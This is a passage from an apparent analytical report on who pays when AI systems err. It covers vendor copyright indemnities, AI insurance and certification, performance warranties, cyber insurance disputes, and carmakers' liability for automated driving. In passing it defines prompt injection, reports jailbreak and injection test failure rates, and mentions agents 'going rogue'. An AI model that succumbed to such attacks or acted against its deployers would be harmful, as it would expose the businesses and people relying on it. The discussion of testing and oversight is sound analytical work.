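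Microsoft generally gives customers six months to adopt a new safeguard, but requirements for a new service, feature, model or use case can apply as soon as it launches. The conditions can therefore change in the middle of a contract, even though Microsoft promises not to change its main terms during a subscription.

A customer that makes a claim has to prove that it met every requirement, whereas the American tying rule for consumer warranties puts the burden of proof on the maker. The customer submits its test report only when it makes a claim, so it could pay for the service for years without learning that it doesn't qualify. Microsoft runs the filters on its own systems and could presumably warn a customer that had switched one off. It already reserves the right to run automated checks for violations of its usage rules.

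### A copied passage in a gardening magazine

Suppose a magazine publisher builds a writing assistant on Azure OpenAI. The assistant drafts an article about pruning roses that includes 300 words from a recent gardening book, and the publisher prints it without noticing. The book's author sues, and the settlement and legal fees come to $250,000. The table shows who would pay in five situations, assuming the publisher met all the other conditions.

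| What the publisher did | Who pays under Microsoft's terms | Who would pay under a causal-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every safeguard and the test report | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Switched off the filter for protected text | Publisher | Publisher |
| Switched off the jailbreak filter, though nobody tried a jailbreak | Publisher | Microsoft |
| Never tested the assistant | Publisher | Publisher |
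| Tested it and fixed the problems, but lost the report | Publisher | Microsoft |

In the first situation, the filter was set to block, so the passage reached the publisher only because the filter missed it. For writing tools, Microsoft therefore pays mainly when its own filter fails. This gives it a reason to improve the filter, as residual liability for manufacturers would.

In the third and fifth situations, the publisher forfeits Microsoft's defense even though its lapse didn't cause the copying. Microsoft must defend the publisher only "if all the following additional conditions are met," but a jailbreak filter can't stop copying that doesn't involve a jailbreak, and losing a report after the tests doesn't make the assistant copy more. Some insurance law softens such conditions by requiring a causal link between the breach and the loss, but Microsoft's commitment is a term in a software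 contract.

Customers at least forfeit cover only for the application that produced the disputed output. If the publisher also ran a chatbot without the required filters, it would keep its cover for the writing assistant. Some of the rules also come close to a causal-link rule. Customers who use the asynchronous filter lose cover only for the material it flags late. For annotated code, cover depends on whether the customer complied with the license for the code in dispute. Microsoft could have written the jailbreak condition the same way, so that it defeated a claim only when the output came from a jailbreak.

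Microsoft's volume licensing agreements can also require a customer to defend Microsoft against some intellectual property claims. The commitment suspends that duty for a product's output only if the customer met the conditions. If the author sued Microsoft as well, a publisher that had lost its report might have to pay for Microsoft's defense in addition to its own.

Even a publisher that kept every safeguard in place might not collect. If the passage had come from a famous novel, Microsoft could argue that professional editors should have recognized it. The "should have known" condition brings back the vague standard that a list of safeguards was supposed to replace, although a guarantee would be hard to write without some exception for obvious copying.

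Like the clinic's patient, the author has the same claim against the publisher in all five situations. Microsoft's promise matters to the author only if the publisher couldn't pay the claim on its own.

### Safeguards that Microsoft controls itself

The listed safeguards don't apply to Copilots whose safety systems the customer can't change. A company whose staff write letters with such a Copilot doesn't have to draft an instruction against infringement or keep a test report. It still has to meet the general conditions, such as having the rights to any documents its staff put into the Copilot.

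A developer that controls a safeguard has little reason to make it a condition of the guarantee, because the customer can't switch it off and nobody has to argue about records later. The clinic's developer could similarly lock the allergy prompt on and remove that condition from the contract. Conditions are more useful for safeguards that only the deployer can provide, such as a doctor comparing the summary with the patient's file.

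Adjustable filters can also be useful when customers have good reasons to want different settings. A legal publisher, for example, might need to quote long passages that a strict filter would block. If Microsoft fixed every setting, it might make the filters too strict, because it would avoid copyright claims while customers like this lost useful output. An adjustable filter lets the customer decide whether the extra output is worth losing the indemnity.

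By this reasoning, Microsoft could drop some of its conditions by adding an instruction against infringement to every request itself and keeping the jailbreak filter on for customers who don't need to change it. SAMexpert notes that customers with adjustable products must currently follow the list even if they keep the default settings. Testing is a better condition, because only the customer knows what its finished application will do and which documents it will draw on.

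### Indemnities from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI also promises to cover copyright and other intellectual property claims over output from its developer API and enterprise products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, exclude cases where the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features." The word "relevant" could help a customer who made a harmless mistake. The magazine publisher, for instance, could argue that a jailbreak filter was not relevant to a passage obtained without a jailbreak.

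Some of OpenAI's other exclusions are harsher than Microsoft's. One excludes output that someone has modified or combined with products OpenAI did not provide. Read literally, it would end the publisher's cover if an editor shortened two sentences of the pruning article, as editors routinely do. Microsoft excludes modified output only when the customer knew or should have known that the result was likely to infringe. OpenAI also excludes beta features and a tool that creates synthetic voices. But its service terms don't require the customer to test its application or keep a report.

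Google Cloud offers one indemnity for claims about the data it used to train its models and another for claims about their output. The second assumes that the customer follows responsible AI practices. This distinction is sensible because customers control how they use the output but not what data the models were trained on. Google's terms, excerpted in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, exclude output that a customer uses after receiving notice of a claim from the copyright owner, and limit the indemnity to paid services. Google offers no indemnity for products it hasn't fully released, according to terms quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*.

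Anthropic began offering an indemnity in late 2023. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists exclusions for some claims related to customers' prompts, for prohibited uses and for deliberate wrongdoing. These exclusions are closer to a ban on misuse than to a list of required safeguards. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's indemnity covers claims about its training data as well as its output. Customers must also indemnify Anthropic for some claims.

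Microsoft's conditions are the most detailed of the four. They require more work from a customer, but the customer can check its settings against a list. Under a condition of "responsible" use, it might not find out what that means until there is a dispute. A small firm without a lawyer might therefore prefer the list, provided someone there knows it exists.

### Who pays when someone is hurt

These promises concern intellectual property, and developers handle physical injuries very differently. Microsoft's terms define *high-risk use* as any use in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury or damage to property or the environment. The customer must design its application so that people remain reasonably safe if the service fails. The customer must also indemnify Microsoft against claims arising from such use, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. This indemnity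 has no cap, although most AI vendors cap what they owe their customers.

If a small software company had built the clinic's summarizing tool on Azure, the tool would probably count as a high-risk use. If the patient with the penicillin allergy sued Microsoft, the software company would have to pay Microsoft's damages and legal fees, unless a law barred that contract term. The company would also have to maintain safeguards, as the magazine publisher does, but would get no protection in return.

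OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. It sells a version of ChatGPT for health care, but tells users to verify the information and not to rely mainly on the output when making decisions about a patient. For its AI agents, OpenAI makes users responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them appropriately. How much supervision is appropriate depends on the task and its possible consequences, so a user can't tell in advance how much would be enough.

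Microsoft also sells models from other companies and publishes extra terms for them. Some of these developers don't cover copyright claims either. Customers who use some of Meta's Llama models must indemnify Meta against any third party's claim related to that use. The terms for Black Forest Labs' image-generation models require customers to filter the output for infringing material or review it before distributing it. Customers must also indemnify the company against claims about the output and give up their own claims against it over inadequate filtering. Mistral does promise to defend customers against claims that its products infringe, but not if the claim arises from a change that someone else made to the output.

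Black Forest Labs' terms are a clear example of what critics of conditional guarantees fear. The customer does the supervising and bears the loss, and the developer gains little from making its model less likely to copy. Under Microsoft's commitment, the customer does much of the same work, but Microsoft pays if copying happens anyway.

Developers may cover copyright claims but not injuries partly because their customers asked for copyright protection. Smith and Nowbar wrote that some customers were worried about infringement claims. According to JD Supra, Adobe, Shutterstock, IBM and others were also offering protection by the end of 2023. Copying is also easier to manage, because software can compare output with known works, whereas no filter can compare a summary with everything a doctor needs to know about a patient. Still, the spread of copyright indemnities suggests that hospitals might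 get better terms on injuries if enough of them refused to buy without a guarantee.

### Can customers meet the conditions?

Berry (2025), an analyst who advises Microsoft's customers, predicted in *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft's AI Services* that most customers would never be able to use Microsoft's protection. Berry wrote that the conditions cover governance, education and technology, and that meeting them would probably require extra services and staff training.

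This is an analyst's judgment, not a count of customers or rejected claims, and it seems too pessimistic about the technical part. Turning on two filters and adding a sentence to the model's instructions should take an engineer very little time. The general conditions are harder to meet, because a company with 10,000 employees can hardly know whether each of them had the rights to every document they pasted into a Copilot. These conditions also apply to fixed products.

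The tests may cost some customers more than the cover is worth. Suppose the magazine publisher has a 1 percent chance each year of facing a $250,000 claim. The commitment then saves it an average of $2,500 a year, which is less than the $10,000 it would spend on annual tests. A cautious publisher might still run them, because a $250,000 bill could ruin it or because it wants to avoid copying anyway. But a publisher that skips the tests forfeits its cover, so it has less reason to keep the other safeguards. Under a causal-link rule, it would still have a reason to keep the filters on, at least for claims that testing could not have prevented.

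### Reducing copying through training

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) bases customer protection on how the developer trains the model rather than on what the customer does with the filters. It examines how training could make ordinary users very unlikely to copy a protected work by accident.

In the paper, a user is *blameless* if they would be very unlikely to copy the work using a model that never had access to it. Training provides *clean-room copy protection* if blameless users are also very unlikely to copy the work with the real model. Someone who pastes in a chapter and asks for it back gets no protection, because they would copy it with either model.

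A developer that trained its model this way could offer an indemnity without requiring filters, tests or reports. It could cover every user and accept that it would sometimes pay for deliberate copying. An unconditional indemnity normally gives customers a reason to be careless, but carelessness would matter less here because the training would keep the risk of accidental copying low whatever settings the customer chose.

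Cohen proves that a technique called *differential privacy* can provide this protection under certain conditions. The technique limits how much any single item in the training data can affect the model, usually by adding random noise during training. The noise tends to make the model less accurate, and offsetting this can take much more data and computing power.

The proof also requires that at most one item in the training data derives from each protected work. Deleting identical files is not enough, because a popular book also appears online in pirated copies, long quotations and fan translations. The developer would have to find nearly all of these among billions of documents. The most famous works would be the hardest to deduplicate, and they are also the ones a model is most likely to memorize.

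## AI insurance and certification: cover that depends on controls

A developer's promise to pay is worth little if the developer runs out of money, which could happen to a small developer if a bad update brought claims from dozens of clinics at once. An insurer can back the promise by collecting premiums and paying claims from its own funds. Because it pays the claims, the insurer has a reason to require safeguards, but it often needs someone else to check them.

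Ordinary business insurance may not cover AI errors. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether an *AI agent*, a system that takes actions on its own, fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker, or who is liable for a loss it causes. AI exclusions are also becoming more common in standard policies. Rosanes's *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell began selling smaller firms a separate policy in November to fill the gap.

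### The AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that combines a safety standard for AI agents, an audit and an insurance policy. When it launched in July 2025, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared the arrangement to car insurance that costs less for a car with airbags, according to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

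The standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of them. For example, a company must have a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review and hire outsiders at least every three months to test whether the agent produces harmful or out-of-scope answers.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC checks the agent against the standard and helps the company fix any gaps. It then tests the agent with realistic attacks, such as *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. The auditors include Schellman, where Sigman works, and the standards body BSI.

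The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with two of AIUC's founders, Kvist said that the failure rate for certain attacks is sometimes as high as 25 percent in the first round of tests. He said that fixes often reduce the rate by 90 percent, which would leave 2.5 percent, but only for the kinds of attack the testers tried. The host, Nathan Labenz, who had invested in AIUC, raised a study in which human attackers got past every defense. Kvist conceded that there was no neat answer to when testing should stop.

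In 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy for AI voice agents, which answer customers' calls and book appointments. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company says firms can now insure against problems such as an agent giving a customer wrong information, but its announcement omits the policy's limit and exclusions.

ElevenLabs is the developer here, and the businesses that build agents on its platform are the deployers. They have built more than three million agents, so the tests can't have examined most of them individually. ElevenLabs says that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75%" of the way to its own certificate. The deployer has to do the rest, and one deployer that handles property inquiries finished in four weeks. This division of work is sensible because ElevenLabs can build a safeguard once for everyone but doesn't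 know what each business will tell its agent to do.

The insurance that comes with certification can also cover the developer's customers. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that customers of Lovable, whose agent writes software, are insured through Lloyd's of London against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the price and availability of cover depend on the audit results, so a developer that does badly may pay more or get no cover.

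A buyer should still read the report behind the certificate. The standard often requires a company to disclose how it handles a risk without setting a level it must reach, because a hospital and a shop may tolerate different risks. The cybersecurity executive Zeltser adds in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the developer chooses which agent to certify, and that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. A clinic, for example, would want to know whether the certified agent was the same version as its own and was connected to the same records.

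### One company with four jobs

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the outside auditors, and the developer picks one of them. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid those agencies to rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings. A certifier whose customers want to pass is under similar pressure, as the installers' certifiers were in the British insulation schemes.

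Kvist replied on the podcast that the rating agencies had no direct financial stake in the bonds they rated, whereas AIUC loses money when a certified agent fails. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani explained that AIUC would work as a *managing general agent*, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would carry the losses and pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so large claims would leave it with little or nothing. Kvist added that if losses were high, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

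This sets AIUC apart from the rating agencies, but its direct stake may be small. Suppose a developer pays AIUC $50,000 for certification and pays insurers a $100,000 premium, and AIUC receives a fifth of the insurers' profit. In a year without claims, AIUC earns at most $20,000 from the policy. If the agent causes a $5 million loss, AIUC loses that $20,000 but keeps the $50,000 fee. So its main reason to be strict is the threat that insurers will leave, and they may need several years of high claims to tell whether AIUC was lax or unlucky.

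The reply also doesn't apply to a certified developer that buys no insurance. Dattani expects almost every valuable AI product to need outside testing, but thinks some low-risk ones won't need cover. AIUC would collect the fee for certifying those products and bear none of the losses. The insurers could reduce both problems by choosing and paying the testers themselves. This would also be a useful precaution if states gave private certifiers an official role.

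### Prices without a history of claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. Dattani said in late 2025 that they had little such data for AI and no good way to collect it, because companies often absorb small losses without telling an insurer. He cited a study by the accounting firm EY in which large companies reported AI losses of around a million dollars and smaller ones reported losses of thousands or tens of thousands. These figures are for losses, not insurance claims, so they don't show how often insurers pay or which conditions insurers cite when they refuse.

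AIUC uses test data instead. If an agent leaks customer records in 0.2 percent of simulated attacks and a leak costs $50,000, an insurer that expects 100 real attacks a year would predict $10,000 in annual losses, and one that expects 1,000 would predict $100,000. The tests measure the failure rate but not the number of real attacks, which changes the prediction tenfold in this example. They are more useful for comparing two agents that do the same job, because the unknown number of attacks multiplies both predictions by the same factor.

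### A warranty that the software will perform

An insurer can also back a narrower promise, that an AI product will perform as well as its seller claims. Armilla, an AI insurance startup, sells such warranties with support from established insurers. Ordinary *errors and omissions* insurance covers a seller against claims that its work was faulty, and the customer typically has to sue the seller to reach the money. Under a performance warranty, the customer can collect without a lawsuit, as an insurance specialist explains in Weldon (2025), *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*

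One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024) is a sample term sheet for Armilla's warranty. Armilla first assesses the model and writes a verification report, which sets out measures of performance and fairness. If the model falls short of these measures, the buyer notifies the seller, gives it time to fix the problem, and can apply to Armilla for reimbursement. Armilla will pay at most the annual cost of the model.

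Suppose the clinic pays $60,000 a year for its summarizing tool, and the report states that the tool includes at least 98 percent of allergies. The warranty would cost 3 to 5 percent of the subscription, or $1,800 to $3,000. Armilla also charges $10,000 to $20,000 for the assessment, but only once per model, however many customers buy it. If the tool includes only 90 percent of allergies, the clinic can recover up to $60,000.

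The warranty would pay nothing in the case of the patient with the penicillin allergy. At 98 percent, the tool can omit 200 of every 10,000 allergies and still perform as promised, and one of those omissions may put someone in intensive care. Even if the tool had missed the threshold, $60,000 would cover only a small part of the clinic's $500,000 loss. The product is useful protection against paying for software that doesn't work, but it does not insure the buyer against the harm that software causes.

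The exclusions narrow the promise further. Armilla doesn't pay if the clinic's data are incomplete or misleading compared with the data in the assessment, if the clinic uses the tool for an unapproved purpose, or if the failure results from a cyberattack or an *adversarial attack*, in which someone deliberately tricks the model. It also doesn't pay if the seller modifies the model in a way that changes its performance, which the clinic can't prevent even if it follows the rules on data and use.

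That exclusion is fair, because Armilla tested only the old version. The clinic could protect itself by requiring the developer to pay for any decline in performance after an update, or to have Armilla test the new version first. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* suggests that some deals are now broader than the sample. In one, a seller used the warranty to support its claims about a banking assistant's resistance to jailbreaking.

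Armilla's stake is more direct than AIUC's. The term sheet limits Armilla's promise to the accuracy of its own verification work, so it pays when a model performs worse than Armilla predicted in its report and no exclusion applies. The low price suggests that Armilla expects to pay rarely. If each claim cost the full limit, a premium of 3 to 5 percent of that limit would cover claims from at most 3 to 5 percent of customers each year, before expenses.

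### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have required safeguards for longer than AI insurers have. A common one is *multi-factor authentication*, in which users log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

On 25 February 2024, attackers hit the City of Hamilton, Ontario, with ransomware. By July 2025 the recovery had cost 18.3 million Canadian dollars, of which more than 14 million went to outside experts, according to CP24 (2025). The city's insurer refused to pay any of it because the city had not finished installing multi-factor authentication. Global News (2025) reports that the policy excluded losses where the lack of this authentication was the root cause of the breach. A third party hired by the city to review the refusal concluded that it was consistent with the policy.

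A lawyer for the city told councillors that staff had known about the requirement since the fall of 2022. CBC reported that they began a pilot in a few departments the next year and were preparing to extend it when the attack came. The condition pushed the city toward a better safeguard, but too slowly. The city could easily delay acting on the threat of a refused claim, whereas a quarterly test with a higher premium for failing it might have sped things up.

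*Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022) concerned a company's statement to its insurer that it used multi-factor authentication. International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, made the statement on a form its chief executive signed when the company applied for a cyber policy. Travelers issued the policy in April, for $1 million according to Reed Smith (2022). After a ransomware attack in May, Travelers found that ICS had been using multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall and not its server, according to Browne Jacobson.

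Travelers sued in July, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known. It asked for *rescission*, which cancels a policy as though it had never existed. Rescission is harsher than refusing one claim because it would also have removed cover for a firewall breach or a privacy lawsuit unrelated to the server. ICS agreed to rescission on 30 August, according to National Law Review, so the court never had to decide whether the missing safeguard had contributed to the attack.

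Both insurers discovered or acted on the gap only after an attack. AIUC's tests before and during the policy should catch more of these gaps while the customer can still fix them. The three kinds of cover compare as follows:

| | AIUC-backed policy | Armilla's sample warranty | Hamilton's cyber policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises to pay | Outside insurers | Armilla | The city's insurer |
| What the other party must do | Earn the certificate and undergo quarterly tests | Use the model as the report describes | Use multi-factor authentication |
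| Who checks | AIUC and an outside auditor | Armilla, before the warranty starts | The insurer, when the city claims |
| If a condition fails | A higher price or no cover | No payment for excluded failures | No payment if the missing safeguard was the root cause |
| What an injured outsider can recover | Damages from the insured firm, which the policy may fund | Nothing from the warranty | Damages from the city, which may have to fund them itself |

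Two studies from 2023 give very different estimates of how well the required safeguard, multi-factor authentication, prevents attacks. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer and colleagues examined Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity and estimated that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent, and by 98.6 percent for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims and found that companies using multi-factor authentication broadly were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack.

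The figures are compatible because one is about accounts and the other is about companies. An attacker who can't get into a protected account can look for an unprotected one or exploit a flaw in software that doesn't ask for a password. A clinic could have the same problem with an allergy prompt that works almost every time it appears but is missing from half of the clinic's software.

Neither study measures the effect of insurers' requirements. Some companies would have adopted the safeguard anyway, and those that adopted it may have been more careful in other ways. Marsh McLennan also relied on companies' descriptions of their own security, which can be wrong, as ICS's allegedly was.

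### When the logging was off

Hamilton's policy let the insurer refuse the claim if a lack of multi-factor authentication had caused the breach, and the two sides disagreed about whether it had. Cyrus Tehrani, the city's acting chief information officer, told reporters that the attack would have succeeded even with multi-factor authentication in place. Under a forfeiture clause, the insurer could have refused the claim regardless of what caused the breach.

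Section 11 of Britain's Insurance Act 2015 sets a causal-link rule for policy terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. An insurer can't refuse a claim because the customer broke such a term if the customer shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the actual loss in the circumstances in which it happened. The rule does not apply to a term that defines the insured risk as a whole, such as one limiting a policy to a clinic's work in Britain.

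Suppose a British clinic is insured against errors in the summaries its AI tool writes, on the condition that it keeps the tool's logging on. A technician switches the logging off during a repair and forgets to turn it back on. A week later the tool omits a penicillin allergy, the doctor misses it, and the patient sues. The clinic would get nothing under a forfeiture clause, but under section 11 whether the insurer must pay depends on what the logs were for.

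| Purpose of the logging | Forfeiture | Section 11 | An exclusion worded like Hamilton's |
|---|---|---|---|
| To trace break-ins | No payment | Insurer pays, if the clinic proves the error had nothing to do with a break-in | Insurer pays |
| To let staff look for repeated errors each week | No payment | No payment if a check could have revealed the problem in time | Insurer probably pays, since the missing log was not the root cause |
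| Only to provide evidence for claims | No payment | Probably no payment | Insurer pays |

The missing record in the last row may leave the clinic without section 11's protection, even though it seems the most harmless breach. Section 11 applies only to terms that tend to reduce the risk of loss, and a rule that exists purely to preserve evidence arguably doesn't. A late usage report could fall outside the section for the same reason. A clinic that wants protection from having claims refused over paperwork therefore has to negotiate for it.

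The clinic also has to prove that the missing logs made no difference, which may be hard because the logs might have been its best evidence. If it keeps the original summary and the patient's file separately from the logs, it could at least show that the allergy was in the file and that the tool left it out. A business insurer can also replace section 11 with a harsher term if it writes the term clearly and takes sufficient steps to draw the customer's attention to it.

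### When a guarantee counts as insurance

Section 11 applies only to insurance contracts. A developer's guarantee is usually an ordinary contract term, so the developer can make customers forfeit the guarantee if they don't meet its conditions, and can require them to prove that they did, as Microsoft does for copyright claims. But if a guarantee looks too much like insurance, the developer may need an insurance license.

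In *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees*, Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025) explain that American states differ on when a guarantee counts as insurance, and that there is little precedent for AI. Courts in several states look at a contract's main purpose. A guarantee is less likely to be treated as insurance if it is incidental to selling the product and covers risks that the developer controls. Selarnick and Hoffnagle advise developers to keep the limit on payouts close to the product's price, include the guarantee's cost in that price instead of charging a separate fee, and exclude events beyond their control.

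The clinic's hypothetical guarantee goes against much of this advice. It pays up to $300,000 per claim on a tool that might cost $60,000 a year, and it covers errors that reached the patient partly because a doctor missed them. Charging a separate fee for each summary would discourage overuse of the tool, but it would make the guarantee look even more like insurance. Lowering the limit to $60,000 would reduce the legal risk, but the developer would then cover only 12 percent of the $500,000 loss. In the earlier example, the developer had to bear 80 percent of the loss before the fix was worth making.

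A developer could instead pay a licensed insurer to issue the promise. The limit could then exceed the price of the tool without the developer acting as an unlicensed insurer. The developer would still need a reason to improve the model, so the insurer would have to leave the developer with part of each loss or raise its premium when the model did badly in the tests.

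## Automated driving and autonomous diagnosis: makers that accept liability within set conditions

Some makers accept liability for their system's errors only when it is used within stated limits, such as on certain roads, at certain speeds or for certain patients. These limits are conditions like those in Microsoft's copyright commitment, but the maker can often enforce them in software, so the customer is less likely to break one by accident.

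What the driver must do depends on the car's level of automation, which engineers rate from 0 to 5. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) explains the scale. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over when prompted.

### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Mercedes's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system for slow highway traffic. The California DMV (2023) approved it only for use in daylight, at up to 40 mph, on highways in five regions and the interstate to Nevada. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain and heavy fog. Mercedes had to show $5 million in insurance or a bond, and owners had to watch a video before the company would activate the system.

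The owner's manual, Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), lists many more limits. Drive Pilot may be unavailable in low temperatures, near a tunnel, or when pedestrians are close to the lane. It needs a car in front at a suitable distance and a camera view of the driver's head and both eyes, so very dark sunglasses can disable it. If the conditions aren't met, the driver generally can't turn it on, or the car signals them to take over. A clinic that switches off its allergy prompt, by contrast, can keep using its tool and find out much later that it has lost its guarantee.

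While the system is on, the driver can use the car's screen to watch a film or work. They have to stay awake and belted into their seat, and take over if something is obviously wrong with the car.

When Mercedes's Drive Pilot needs the driver to take over, red lights pulse on the steering wheel and a warning tone sounds. If the driver doesn't react, the tone speeds up and the seat belt tightens. After at most ten seconds (nearly 600 feet at 40 mph), the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop. It then unlocks the doors and calls for help if it can. Mercedes designed the system to keep driving during the handover, so that it never relies on the driver to deal with a sudden danger.

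### What Mercedes agreed to pay for

In March 2022 the magazine Road & Track reported that Mercedes would accept full legal responsibility whenever Drive Pilot was active. The company's own statements were narrower. According to Thatcham Research's *Mercedes-Benz to accept liability for accidents when Automated Driving System engaged*, Mercedes would accept responsibility for collisions directly caused by a fault in its technology, but not if the driver had "failed to comply with their duty of care". IoT World Today's *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (2022) gives the example of a driver who ignores a request to take over.

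In 2023, Mercedes worded its commitment differently, saying that if a customer uses the system as instructed and it "fails to perform as designed, we stand behind our product" (quoted in Creative Collaboration, *Mercedes’ Drive Pilot automated system poses legal questions*, 2023). This wording could exclude some of the hardest cases. If Drive Pilot hit a mattress because its engineers never considered mattresses, Mercedes could argue that the system performed as designed. Guerra and colleagues would call this a design limitation, and their residual liability rule would make the manufacturer pay.

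Two lawyers, Nelson and Niehaus (2022), called the commitment "practically illusory" in its effect on American consumers and insurers. Mercedes-Benz's 2024 explanation of the law supports them. The company wrote that liability depends on the individual case. A careless driver and the car's owner are liable for the damage, and the manufacturer may be liable for a product defect, as with a conventional car. An injured pedestrian would therefore have much the same claims with or without the commitment.

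The ten-second handover could also cause disputes. The manual tells the driver to be ready to take control "immediately", but the car waits up to ten seconds before making an emergency stop. If the car hits something in the sixth second, while the driver is still putting down a book, Mercedes and the driver could disagree about whether the driver was too slow.

They would at least have good evidence. The car stores the time of each takeover request and each change of control, and a separate recorder saves sensor data in certain crashes. The times aren't sent to Mercedes, but the owner can have a qualified workshop read them out. By contrast, the clinic in the penicillin case might have to ask the developer for its logs.

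Mercedes could also change the limits after selling the car. In June 2025 it had dealers install an update that let Drive Pilot work in more situations, including certain construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025). But the limits were still too tight for most buyers. In January 2026, Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported that Mercedes had temporarily dropped the system. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision partly to rising costs and limited usability. Even the faster German version, which worked at up to 95 km/h (59 mph), attracted too few customers, according to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*.

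The new S-Class has an advanced Level 2 system instead of Drive Pilot, and the driver is always responsible. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. Mercedes's promise to pay came only with a system that buyers could seldom use, so Drive Pilot's poor sales don't show that buyers place no value on such a promise.

### BYD pays while the driver still supervises

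The Chinese carmaker BYD made a broader promise in July 2025, when it pledged to cover losses from automated parking in China by cars with its God's Eye system, according to ChinaEVHome's *BYD Promises Full Liability Coverage for L4-Equivalent Smart Parking System* (2025). Owners claim from BYD instead of their insurer, so their premiums don't rise. The pledge covers repairs, injuries and damage to other people's property. It has no cap and lasts for the life of the car, according to an enthusiastic article by 汽车显微镜, *比亚迪全球首创智驾双兜底 真敢赔!* (2026).

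Reports differ on what triggers payment. Insurance-Canada.ca's *China’s BYD takes on liability for its new Level-4 autonomous parking system* (2025) describes cover for malfunctions and algorithm errors, whereas ChinaEVHome describes cover for any damage while the feature is in use. 汽车显微镜 reports that the pledge covers only accidents that the system caused, and only if the car was at fault and the driver used the feature properly. The broadest version would be better for owners, because they wouldn't have to show that the software made a mistake.

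In May 2026 BYD extended the pledge to a Level 2 city-driving function for one year (BYD, 2026). The driver still has to supervise and remains legally responsible, but BYD pays if the car is at fault and the driver was using the function properly. Tesla has never made such a commitment for its comparable system, Full Self-Driving, according to Electrek's *BYD will pay for crashes on its FSD competitor*.

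慧保天下's *比亚迪免费、无上限兜底智驾高阶功能风险* (2026), a Chinese insurance trade report, sets out the terms of BYD's pledge. It applies to anyone driving the car, but not to commercial vehicles or to other functions such as adaptive cruise control. The owner first gets the traffic police to determine who was at fault. BYD's technical department then decides whether the accident qualifies, with no published criteria and no outside reviewer. BYD recommends telling the ordinary insurer at the same time, so that the owner can claim on that policy if BYD refuses. This is good advice, since the British household with the faulty heat pump lost its cover by pursuing the installer first.

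The first reported claim came a day after the announcement. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that a car in Shenzhen hit the vehicle ahead while using the city function. The system took no emergency action, and the driver braked only at the moment of impact. The owner had passed the test on driver assistance that BYD requires, and BYD agreed to pay in full in less than 24 hours. BYD could have argued that an attentive driver would have braked earlier, but it treated the driver's failure to catch the error as part of the risk it had agreed to cover. However, a serious injury in the tenth month would be a better test of the guarantee, because this collision was minor and refusing to pay that week would have been terrible publicity.

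慧保天下 reports that use of the feature rose from 21 to 93 percent after the parking pledge. This fits the prediction by Guerra and colleagues that people use a product more when someone else pays for the accidents. BYD probably welcomes the extra use, which gives it data and helps sell its technology, but it charges no per-trip fee to cover the added risk. The figure doesn't show whether owners watched the car less carefully.

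Other Chinese carmakers offer similar cover. 周 and 周 (2026), in *车企集体推出智驾“兜底”服务，但真能“兜”得住吗？*, counted two, including BYD, that had launched it within a month. At least 12 had earlier offered paid versions, according to 慧保天下. Beijing's financial regulator is developing a new kind of car insurance that would pay first and then recover the money from the responsible party. Outside experts, not the carmaker, would decide what caused the accident.

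### Benavides v. Tesla

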